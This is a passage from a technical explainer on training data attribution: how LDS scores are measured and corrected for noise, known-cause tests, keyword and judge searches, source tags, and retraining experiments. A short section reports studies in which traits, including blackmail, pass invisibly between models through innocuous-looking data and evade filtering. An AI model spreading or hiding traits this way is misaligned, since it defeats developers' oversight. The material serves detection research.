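3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it includes and reverse the sign. The sign has to change because an influence score predicts the effect of leaving an example out.
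4. For each query, rank the subsets by their predicted results and by their actual results, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average this correlation over the queries, of which Park and colleagues used 2,000.

In symbols, if $S_1,\dots,S_M$ are the subsets and $\bar f_q(S_j)$ is the average result on query $q$ for the models trained on $S_j$, the LDS for that query is

$$\text{LDS}_q = \text{rank correlation, over } j=1,\dots,M, \text{ of } \; -\!\!\sum_{z\in S_j}\text{score}_q(z) \;\text{ and }\; \bar f_q(S_j)$$

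The four labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 are few enough to go through every subset of half the data. The query's true value is 2, and the influence scores of the labels were +1.5, +1.0, +0.5 and −3.0. Adding up the scores of the two missing labels gives the predicted change in loss, and ranks the subsets in the same order as step 3:

| Labels kept | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
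| 1 and 2 | −2.5 | −1.88 |
| 1 and 3 | −2.0 | −2.00 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.5 | −1.88 |
| 1 and 10 | +1.5 | +4.13 |
| 2 and 10 | +2.0 | +6.00 |
| 3 and 10 | +2.5 | +8.13 |

The LDS is high, at 0.90, but it uses only ranks, so it isn't lowered by the fact that the predicted increases are only about a third of the actual ones. Most of the agreement also comes from models trained on the 10 doing worse. Among the three subsets without the 10, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings is zero. These scores would therefore not help a developer who had already removed the 10 decide what to remove next.

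### What the published values mean

An LDS can be converted into how often the scores correctly predict which of two random subsets will give the better result on a query. Scores with an LDS of 0.3 are right about 60% of the time and scores with an LDS of 0.8 about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the developer picks the subset with the best predicted result from many random ones, an LDS of 0.3 gives an average gain of about 31% of what perfect predictions would achieve, and an LDS of 0.8 gives about 81%. These figures assume that predictions and results follow a joint bell curve. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found this to be a good approximation for several image and text models.

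Influence scores with an LDS of 0.3 may be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read first, because a person will check each one, but they are a poor basis for deleting data without reviewing it. Scores with an LDS of 0.8 could help a developer choose between two candidate deletions if both resemble the random deletions in the test.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, on passages from Wikipedia, and retrained it 400 times to test the scores on 50 queries. The last column converts each LDS in the way described above:

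| Method | What it uses | LDS | Picks the better of two subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 | 94% |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 | 59% |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 | 56% |

Methods that use more of the training run rank higher, and Quirke and colleagues advise developers to choose the method closest to MAGIC that they have the resources to run. TrackStar scores low because it uses compression.

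Results from other models are similar. MAGIC scored 0.91 on an image classifier trained on 50,000 images and 0.97 on a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on roughly 300,000 instruction examples. TRAK and EK-FAC stayed below 0.4 in all of Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports 0.21 for TRAK on a classifier with about 100 million parameters, trained on ImageNet photographs. Scores above 0.9 have so far come from MAGIC on short training runs, and they fall as researchers remove more of the data.

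An LDS depends on the test as well as the method. For EK-FAC on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, Quirke and colleagues got 0.26, while Vary and colleagues got 0.46. They averaged the scores over ten models and the results over five seeds, and their learning rate was less than a twentieth of the one in the setup that Quirke and colleagues followed. Any of these differences could have raised the LDS. Developers should therefore compare methods within one test, ideally one with training settings close to their own.

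### How a noisy test lowers the score

Vary and colleagues studied how much of a low LDS comes from the test itself. They identified three sources of error: random variation in the retrained models, random variation in the attribution scores, and the limited number of subsets.

Because of run-to-run variation, even perfect predictions of the average result for each subset correlate imperfectly with the results of a few models. Let $\rho$ be the correlation with the true averages, $R$ the number of seeds per subset, and $\lambda$ the noise ratio. This ratio is the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance between the true averages of different subsets. The test will then report about

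$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and a close approximation for rank correlation. Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in three common tests. In one, they trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In another, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and in the third, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. If the true correlation were 0.5 in each case, the reported values would be:

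| Test | Noise ratio | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A method could thus appear to do twice as well on text as on images even if it is equally good at both. The text models are probably less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained model, while the image classifier starts from random parameters. This is encouraging for a company that fine-tunes a language model. But noise does not explain every low score. With five seeds on CIFAR-10, the correction raises an LDS by 30%, so a reported 0.2 becomes only 0.26.

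These noise ratios apply when the researchers remove half of the data. Removing a random 1% changes the results much less. If the effects of examples add up and the noise stays the same, the variance between subsets is about 25 times smaller, and GPT-2's noise ratio rises from 0.39 to nearly 10. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.29 with five seeds and as 0.15 with one. The company's fix will affect only a small part of its data, so a test that removes 1% of the transcripts is more like the fix than one that removes half, but it is also much noisier.

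Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this noise by fixing every random choice. This suits MAGIC, which predicts the outcome of one particular run, but it puts methods that predict the average over many runs at a disadvantage, because the test has only one seed per subset. Some of the large gap between MAGIC and the older methods may therefore come from testing predictions against a single run instead of an average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that MAGIC can also predict the average if the developer repeats the calculation for several runs and averages the predictions.

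Training more models on each subset reduces the noise, but with a fixed amount of compute it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. The spread among models trained on the same subset gives the noise variance $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and the variance of the true averages is then approximately

$$\hat\sigma_F^2 = \text{variance of the measured averages} - \frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

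Using this smaller variance to calculate the correlation removes the bias, and two seeds per subset are enough. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two seeds was much less biased than an uncorrected one from twenty. The advantage grows as more models are retrained. Vary and colleagues prove that the typical error of the corrected estimate falls with the square root of the number of retrained models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Their bound for plain averaging falls only with the cube root, so halving that bound takes eight times as many.

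Researchers may also want a figure they can compare with older results, most of which include the noise. Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-seed LDS using two seeds per subset and two to five times fewer retrained models in total.

The attribution scores also vary from one trained model to another. Averaging the scores of several models generally raises the LDS, but takes more compute. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a larger average to within 0.01 from the disagreement between two sets of scores. The simplest version of TRAK was noisier and needed five sets on CIFAR-10. A developer can use this prediction to decide whether scoring another ten models is worth the compute.

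Using few subsets also biases a rank correlation towards zero. If the true value is 0.5, the measured value will average 0.46 with ten subsets and about 0.495 with 100. Vary and colleagues removed this bias with a classical formula that combines two kinds of rank correlation. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave as accurate an LDS as 96 without it, judged against the result from 300.

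That saving relies on averaging over 2,000 queries, which cancels out most of the random error and leaves bias as the main problem. The company has combined its fifty faulty answers into one query, so random error would be the main problem instead. With 100 subsets, an LDS of 0.5 on one query would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.64. With 32 subsets, the interval would be roughly 0.17 to 0.73, so the method could be nearly useless or good.

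Even with these savings, measuring the LDS can take more than 100 fine-tuning runs, while testing the company's fix needed only 32 in the earlier sample-size calculation. For a single fault, it therefore makes more sense to test the fix. Measuring the LDS is more worthwhile for a team that wants to choose an attribution method and use it repeatedly on similar models.

### What random removals leave untested

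A method can have a high LDS even if it misses the most influential examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* derives an approximation: when the exact scores predict retraining well, the LDS of an estimate is close to the cosine similarity between the full lists of estimated and exact scores. Suppose 5,000 training examples each have an effect of +1, another 5,000 each have an effect of −1, and ten more each have an effect of +10. A method that scores the first 10,000 perfectly but gives the last ten a score of zero would still have an LDS of about 0.95. Those ten would be the obvious place to start a repair, but they have little combined effect on the results of retraining on random subsets compared with the other 10,000.

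Conversely, a method with a low LDS may still put some of the right examples at the top. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK mathematically and concludes that its linear approximation of the network causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they do not apply directly to large language models.

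A method with a good LDS may still fail to predict the effect of removing one example (the leave-one-out effect). Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine methods in *dattri*. For logistic regression, all nine were better than random on the LDS and at predicting leave-one-out effects. For neural networks, TRAK was much better than random on the LDS, but none of the nine predicted leave-one-out effects better than random. Noise probably explains part of this, since removing one example has such a small effect. The LDS was also an unreliable guide to practical usefulness. Two methods that were no better than random on the LDS for neural networks still found mislabelled examples better than chance.

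The LDS also gives every query the same weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* used 100 backward passes to approximate MAGIC's scores for 500 CIFAR-10 queries. One shortcut had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while another had a much larger error, 0.78, but a higher LDS, 0.45. This error depends mainly on the queries that the training data affect most, whereas barely affected queries count just as much in the average LDS. The company should therefore measure the LDS on the returns fault, because a good average over unrelated queries could hide a poor result there.

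The difference between random and targeted removal matters most when a model can learn the same thing from many examples. In the earlier example, 1,000 transcripts mention the returns limit, 900 giving 60 days and 100 giving 30, and the assistant repeats the two limits in those proportions. If the company trains on random halves of its data, each half will contain roughly 450 old transcripts and 50 correct ones. The probability of "60 days" will stay between about 88% and 92% in 19 out of 20 cases. Scores that rank these small differences correctly would earn a high LDS. But fixing the assistant by deletion requires removing nearly all the old transcripts, and no model in the test would be trained with so few of them.

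For this reason, Bae and colleagues, who developed SOURCE, measured the LDS and also removed the top-ranked examples to check whether the model's answers changed. They say it is unclear whether predicting the effects of retraining more accurately leads to better results on practical tasks such as finding mislabelled data. Targeted removals have produced mixed results in real training sets.

Random removal doesn't test predictions about corrections or additions. The score for a correction depends on the gradient of the corrected text, which the usual LDS doesn't use. The company could adapt the procedure by correcting random groups of old transcripts, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions. Each correction would need its own score, but the ranking and correlation would be calculated the same way.

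The LDS also doesn't show how much of the fault a fix will remove. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by at least a factor of ten, and had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph as the actual results. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size. With other methods, the company could train a few models on changed data to work out the scale, but this would only be reliable for similar changes.

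### Testing on a smaller model

Few developers can retrain a large language model hundreds of times. The rest can test the scores on a smaller model, but this helps only if the same data affect both models in similar ways.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They built ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four by selecting data for particular tasks. They trained models of each size on each set and compared the models' losses on six collections of test text. A training set that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss usually did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, although the smaller model used 175 times less compute.

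The small models' losses rose and fell with those of the large model even on two multiple-choice tests where the small models did no better than guessing. This gives the company a reason to compare a small model's loss on "60 days" with its loss on "30 days" instead of counting wrong answers. A small assistant may answer too poorly to show the fault clearly, even if the old transcripts affect it in the same direction as the large one.

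However, the result depended on the task. The 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, predicted the largest models' results poorly on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On individual questions, the 57-million-parameter models matched the large ones for most of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but less well for SQuAD. The returns fault also involves recalling a fact, so small models may predict it less reliably too. Each of these correlations was computed from only ten training sets, and whole sources differ from each other much more than batches of transcripts do.

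In a separate experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and measured how well these predicted the results of retraining the largest one. On ImageNet, scores from a classifier 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the largest classifier itself. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped noticeably only when the difference in size exceeded about 1,000 times. Developers already using TRAK would therefore gain very little by computing the scores on the large model. But an LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether more accurate scores from small models would also work for large ones. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that better methods may behave differently.

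They also used scores from smaller models to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data always beat random data, but the advantage began to shrink when the smaller model used about a quarter of the large model's compute, a much smaller gap than the factor of 175 for comparing whole sources. Although the tasks and measurements differed, this suggests that small models are more reliable for making broad choices of data than for selecting particular documents.

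Another approach is to compare the large model's scores with those of a trusted method, as Heo and colleagues did with EK-FAC. To justify this, they examined 28 sets of scores for GPT-2, most of them compressed, and compared each set's LDS with its agreement with EK-FAC. The rank correlation between the two was 0.84 for overall agreement and 0.95 for agreement about the 20 top-ranked examples.

That supports using EK-FAC as a reference for comparing compressed versions of similar methods, but using it this way would mislead a developer looking for a method better than EK-FAC. In Quirke and colleagues' test, MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly and EK-FAC predicted them poorly, so their scores cannot have agreed closely. MAGIC would therefore have ranked among the worst methods in that test if judged by agreement with EK-FAC, even though it was the best at predicting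 retraining.

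## Testing whether the search finds a known cause, and whether cheaper searches find it too

A known-cause test checks whether a search finds the transcripts that taught the assistant something, when the tester already knows which ones they are. It can take as few as two training runs, far fewer than measuring an LDS, and it is closer to the company's problem.

### How a known-cause test works

The tester can create a known cause by planting it, as Panda and colleagues did with their slanted answers about Joe Biden, or isolate one by picking out every training example that has some property. The tester then trains one model on all the data and another without the planted or isolated examples. If only the first model shows the behaviour, it depends on those examples. Finally, the tester ranks the training data by influence on the behaviour and counts how many of the responsible examples come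 near the top.

The test may have no right answer unless a second training run shows that the model needs the chosen examples to learn the behaviour. If the model behaves the same way without them, other data were enough to teach the behaviour, and a method that ranks those data highly may be correct.

The company could run this test by inventing a rule, such as "customers must return umbrellas in person", and writing it into 200 transcripts. The planted transcripts should be as varied as the real ones, because almost any method would find them if they all contained the same sentence.

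Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are responsible, and recall is the share of responsible examples that the search flags. Suppose the company has 20,000 transcripts, of which 900 give the old returns limit, and looks further and further down a ranking:

| Transcripts flagged | Old-policy transcripts among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
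| 10 | 9 | 90% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 855 | 17% | 95% |

Choosing at random would give a precision of 4.5%. Recall matters more than precision for a repair. In the earlier example with 900 old transcripts and 100 correct ones, deleting the 600 old transcripts in the second row would leave 300, which would lower the probability of "60 days" only from 90% to 75%.

### Grammar and facts in small language models

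*Under the Influence* applies this test to pretraining. The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and chose four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts as targets. Two of the patterns were reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself") and negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation before them. The other two were quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") and word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?"

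For the grammatical patterns, the researchers used a parser to find sentences containing them, then trained second models without those sentences. A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. On negative polarity items, the accuracy of the model trained on the most text fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception among the four patterns was quantifiers after "there", which models trained on more text still handled well, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

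Facts were much harder to isolate. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. For 3,221 of the facts, Wikipedia had at least ten sentences mentioning both halves, and the full model got about 660 of these facts right. The model trained without the removed sentences still got about 400 of the 660 right. It also got some facts right that the full model got wrong, because removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to name it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

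The researchers therefore tested attribution only on the 261 Wikipedia facts that the model lost and 52 from a second corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. This makes the test fair, but it excludes facts that a model can learn from many places, and the returns fault may be more like those.

They then ranked a sample of five million sentences with three influence methods (simple gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) and with BM25, a standard keyword method. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Each ranking used the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence, much like the contrast between "60 days" and "30 days". These were the results for the models trained on the most text:

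| Target | Precision in the top ten, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | up to 86% | lower |
| Question word order | up to 51% | about the same |
| Negative polarity items | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, open-text corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC was the best for all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar was the best for facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 got a perfect result on reflexives because it searches by keyword, and the relevant sentences contain words like "himself".

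The comparison on facts is less fair to BM25. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so contrasting them makes BM25 favor any sentence that mentions France. BM25 did substantially better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. The contrast was essential to the influence methods for reflexives and negative polarity items, but made less difference elsewhere. The company knows both the right and the wrong limit, so it can use the contrast for influence scores and search by keyword for the wrong limit alone.

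All these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not recur.

### Flagged sentences that lack the pattern

Many of the highly ranked sentences were related to the target pattern but did not contain it. A model might learn about "The boy hurt himself" partly from "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. For Wikipedia facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one.

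Some of these sentences probably ranked high because of the method. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A developer who sees many fragments at the top of a list should try a different scaling before drawing conclusions about the data.

The remaining indirect sentences count as errors if the goal is to find the pattern. They may still be real causes of the behaviour, and retraining without them tests this. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by their influence on each phenomenon. They then set aside every sentence that their filters identified as containing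 the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

For each phenomenon, they retrained without these 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they retrained without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency, and without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. They retrained 270 models in total.

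Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every starting model, by 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also reduced accuracy more than removing the sentences BM25 chose. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's evidence.

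One phenomenon Dai and colleagues tested was the choice between "themselves" and "itself" when a relative clause separates the pronoun from its subject. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has the pronoun and a plural subject but no relative clause. Across the 11 phenomena where they could make the comparison, the influential sentences met the structural conditions for a pattern at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. Their vocabulary was only 15% to 33% more similar to that of the test sentences, as measured by BM25, so a keyword search would have missed most of what made them useful.

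For five phenomena, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, and this did less harm than removing the indirect ones. But they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, and many direct sentences remained in the corpus, so the result doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general.

This is good evidence that influence methods find real causes that a strict known-cause test would count as mistakes. But the experiment tested 60,000 sentences at a time, so it does not show that any particular sentence in a top ten is a real cause. The test items also came from the same templates as the queries. The losses tended to be largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing data may only have changed how they reacted to those templates. Nobody checked a sample of the indirect sentences by hand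 for missed examples of the pattern. The experiment also did not cover facts, so it remains unclear whether sentences that mention only Paris help a model recall that Paris is in France.

The company therefore can't dismiss a transcript flagged by an influence method just because it never mentions a returns limit. It can put such transcripts in a separate group and test them in a pilot retraining with a random control.

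### Stating a fact and causing a model to recall it

The difference between containing a pattern and teaching it also helps explain the older result from Chang and colleagues, in which BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. *Under the Influence* cites two similar findings. In one, EK-FAC, used on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, ranked documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In the other, BM25 beat both TracIn and text embeddings at tracing facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning.

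Whether a passage causes a model to recall a fact depends on what the model already knows as well as on the text, because a well-learned fact produces only a small gradient. The gradient on the right answer's score is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to other answers, so it is 90 times as large when the right answer has a probability of 10% as when it has 99%. Passages that repeat a fact or appear late in training can therefore have little influence even though they are relevant.

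Conversely, a passage can make an answer more likely without stating the fact, perhaps by mentioning the answer often or by using the same phrasing as the question. Some influential sentences in Wikipedia contained "capital of" but named a different country or neither half of the fact. Ranking passages by their influence on a concept inside the model, instead of on the loss, may reduce this problem.

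For the returns fault, the company should mainly look for transcripts that contain the wrong limit. Each is out of date whether or not it had much influence on the current model. If the company deletes only the influential ones, the next model can learn the same limit from the others. BM25 therefore suits this task better than an influence score, though it would not suit a fault such as an impatient tone, where no single statement is wrong.

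### Wrong labels and unusual examples

Developers can also search for bad data before they notice a fault in the model. The usual influence-based method is self-influence, which estimates how much worse the model would do on a training example if it had been trained without it. A mislabeled example tends to have high self-influence because the other examples support a different label, so the model can learn the wrong one only from the example itself.

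*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared self-influence with three scores based on an example's effect on separate validation data. The researchers planted errors in three image datasets and three tabular ones, usually in 10% of the examples, and calculated all four scores with TracIn. Self-influence was the best at finding randomly changed labels. It did worse when errors were rare, and much worse when they affected only one class. The weakest score added up an example's helpful and harmful effects, which can cancel out.

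None of the scores reliably found anomalies, such as pictures of clothing in a dataset of handwritten digits. One image classifier learned to give the anomalous pictures their assigned labels with 100% accuracy. The scores probably failed because the pictures were so easy to learn that they soon stopped producing large gradients. In one of the tabular datasets, Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare. Self-influence found all the rare examples after the first pass through the data, but almost none when the researchers added up the scores over the whole training run.

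The researchers also told each method how many errors to look for, which a company would not know. Self-influence could badly mislead this company. The old limit appears in 900 of the 1,000 transcripts that mention one, so the model gives it a higher probability than the correct limit. If the model gives the old limit, "60 days", a probability of 90%, the push from an old transcript is proportional to 0.1 and the push from a correct one to 0.9. Self-influence depends on the square of the push, so in a model with one parameter the correct transcripts would score 81 times as high. If the company deleted the highest-scoring transcripts, it would remove the correct policy from its data.

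### Keywords, embeddings and language-model judges

The company can describe the returns fault in a sentence, which makes heuristic searches attractive. They differ mainly in what they miss:

- A keyword search for "60 days" takes seconds and gives a list that anyone can check. It misses "two months", and it also finds transcripts about 60-day warranties.
- Text embeddings can find "two months" and the same statement in French. But a transcript giving 60 days and one giving 30 have nearly the same meaning in other respects, so an embedding search will probably return both.
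- A language-model judge can read the current policy and decide whether each transcript contradicts it. This handles different wordings and separates right from wrong limits, but the judge has to read everything.

A judge would read 10 million tokens to get through 20,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each. The pretraining corpus that Chang and colleagues searched was 16,000 times as long. At that scale, a company would use keywords or embeddings to pick out passages about returns and have the judge read only those.

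The company can check whether a search has found enough by reading a random sample of the transcripts the search did not flag. Suppose a search finds 700 old transcripts, and a person reads 500 of the remaining 19,300 and finds five more. That suggests about 190 missed transcripts and a recall of 78%. Because the sample turned up only five, the true recall could plausibly be from 61% to 92%. This estimate is still more informative than the precision of the top ten, and it requires no training.

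This check works only if a reader can recognise a transcript that caused the behaviour, and judges have the same limitation. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset.

### Causes that a reader cannot see

Anthropic gives an example of a hidden cause. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers trained a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data contained nothing about animals. Other traits, including harmful ones, can also pass between models through data that look harmless. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*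 (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature*, adds that traits can persist even after developers remove them from the training data.

A keyword search for owls would find nothing in these sequences, and a judge would have no reason to flag one list of numbers over another. Influence scores use the model's gradients, so they could in principle detect a signal that those methods miss. But if every sequence contributes a little, ten highly ranked sequences would account for little of the effect, and deleting them would not help. The most useful search may be to check the company's records for which model wrote the data.

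Rosser and colleagues study a similar problem in distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher's answers. They cite an earlier experiment in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another. These traits could still transfer after the experimenter filtered out the documents that obviously displayed them. To study the problem with a known cause, Rosser and colleagues use one dataset from a teacher with a planted trait and another from a clean teacher. They report that a method called GradDiff can identify the planted trait without labelled examples.

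That result is promising for a developer who has no idea what a model has picked up, although naming a trait is not the usual aim of attribution. A developer who knows the trait can test for it, but to fix the model, they also need to know which data to change. If the signal runs through the whole dataset, they may need to change all of it.

### Training the model to name its sources

Developers can prepare a model during training so that the origin of a behaviour is easier to trace later. *DebugLM* describes how to train a model to name the dataset behind each answer. Every training example appears in two forms, one with just the prompt and answer, and one with a special marker before the prompt and a tag naming the dataset after the answer. After training, the model adds a tag to its answer only when a developer includes the marker.

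The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, four by fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. They then took new questions from each dataset and checked how often the model gave the right tag. For comparison, they trained the same models without tags and used other methods to match each answer to a dataset:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
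| Small language model trained as a classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| *DebugLM* | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Text embeddings | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |

On this test, a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better than the tags, and a company could add such a classifier to a model it had already trained. The tags had an advantage on harder tests. When the answer was a single letter in a multiple-choice question, methods that match text had almost no text to compare, and their success on one dataset fell to nearly zero. The tags also beat every other method when the researchers replaced the dataset labels with finer ones, such as a label for each of 199 authors.

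The researchers did not compare the tags with influence functions, and they did not retrain without a dataset to confirm that the answers depended on it. The test counts a tag as correct if it names the dataset that the question came from. A model could pass by learning what each dataset's questions and answers look like, even if it had learned the answer in pretraining. Data that nobody labelled also has no tag. The tags are therefore better evidence of where similar examples are than of what caused a behaviour.

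That may be enough for the returns fault. Before its next fine-tuning run, the company could tag its transcripts by year, though it would have to train on two forms of each one. If the assistant gave an outdated limit again, the company could use the tag to decide which year's transcripts to search first. It could then search those transcripts for the wrong limit with keywords or a judge, and retrain without them to check whether they were responsible.

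## What happened when researchers changed the flagged data

Finding the transcripts behind a fault helps the company only if editing them changes how the next assistant behaves. Several research groups have tested this by retraining models after deleting, repeating, rewriting or suppressing the data that attribution flagged. Their results range from no detectable benefit to a tenfold drop in the unwanted behaviour.

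### Influence scores that barely beat simpler choices, or lost to them

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports mostly negative results. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 harmless ones. After this training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. The 20 examples clearly caused the difference, but the influence methods rarely found them. For each model, the best of three methods ranked a harmful example first only 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 21% for Mistral, compared with 8% for choosing at random.

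A simpler method, which compares the model's internal states on two texts, ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time. For a question about insider trading, it picked instructions for identity theft, while one of the influence methods picked advice on recycling paper. But a developer who wants to clean a dataset needs more than the top example. Only 16% of the 20 examples that the similarity method ranked highest for Mistral were harmful, so deleting them would have left most of the harmful examples in the dataset.

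Li and colleagues also trained models on small sets of the most influential examples. At recognising emotions and transforming sentences, these models did worse than models trained on sets chosen by internal similarity. For simple arithmetic, training on any method's selection worked about as well as training on the full dataset. They did not compare these sets with random ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing examples by influence is better than choosing them at random.

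The researchers suggest three reasons for the poor results, including damping and unstable rankings. Damping is the constant that tools add to the curvature. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, for which damping outweighs the curvature in most directions, so the formula becomes little more than a product of gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without curvature gave similar results. The rankings were also unstable as training went on, which makes it hard to know when to compute them.

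Their third reason is less convincing. Training on harmful examples changed the parameters no more than training on harmless ones did, so they argue that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, and two changes of equal size can have very different effects.

The scores did a little better at cleaning preference data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, and its ratings can then guide reinforcement learning. The researchers scored each pair by its average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the ones that seemed most harmful and trained the model again.

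At best, removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, accuracy could easily differ by 3 percentage points through chance, so the improvement over the full dataset is not statistically significant. This removal did beat removing 10% at random or by gradient similarity. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs, since removing the 30% it rated most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance. To save compute, the researchers had deleted the original posts, so the model had to judge summaries without seeing the text they described. Other preference data might give a different result.

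In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite other recent work in which removing influential examples or giving them more weight worked little better than doing the same to random ones. They asked whether the scores had picked the wrong examples or the researchers had made the wrong change.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on the probability of 300 suitable abstentions. They then took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, so each group was 2.5% of the data. The examples predicted to encourage abstention included a refusal to provide a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. Those predicted to discourage it included a confident comparison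 of two pieces of music when the user had asked whether the model knew them.

The researchers deleted each group, counted it twice or replaced its answers, and retrained four open models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters after each change. To encourage abstention, they replaced each answer with one of 80 stock refusals. To discourage it, they used one of 20 stock agreements to help. They made the same changes to random sets of examples and kept the order of the data fixed.

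Deleting or doubling the flagged examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Some changes even moved abstention in the wrong direction, and neither stronger weights nor larger groups produced a steady trend. Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect generally grew as the researchers rewrote more examples. This table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after they rewrote answers as refusals:

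| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples that should encourage abstention rewritten | Examples that should discourage it rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
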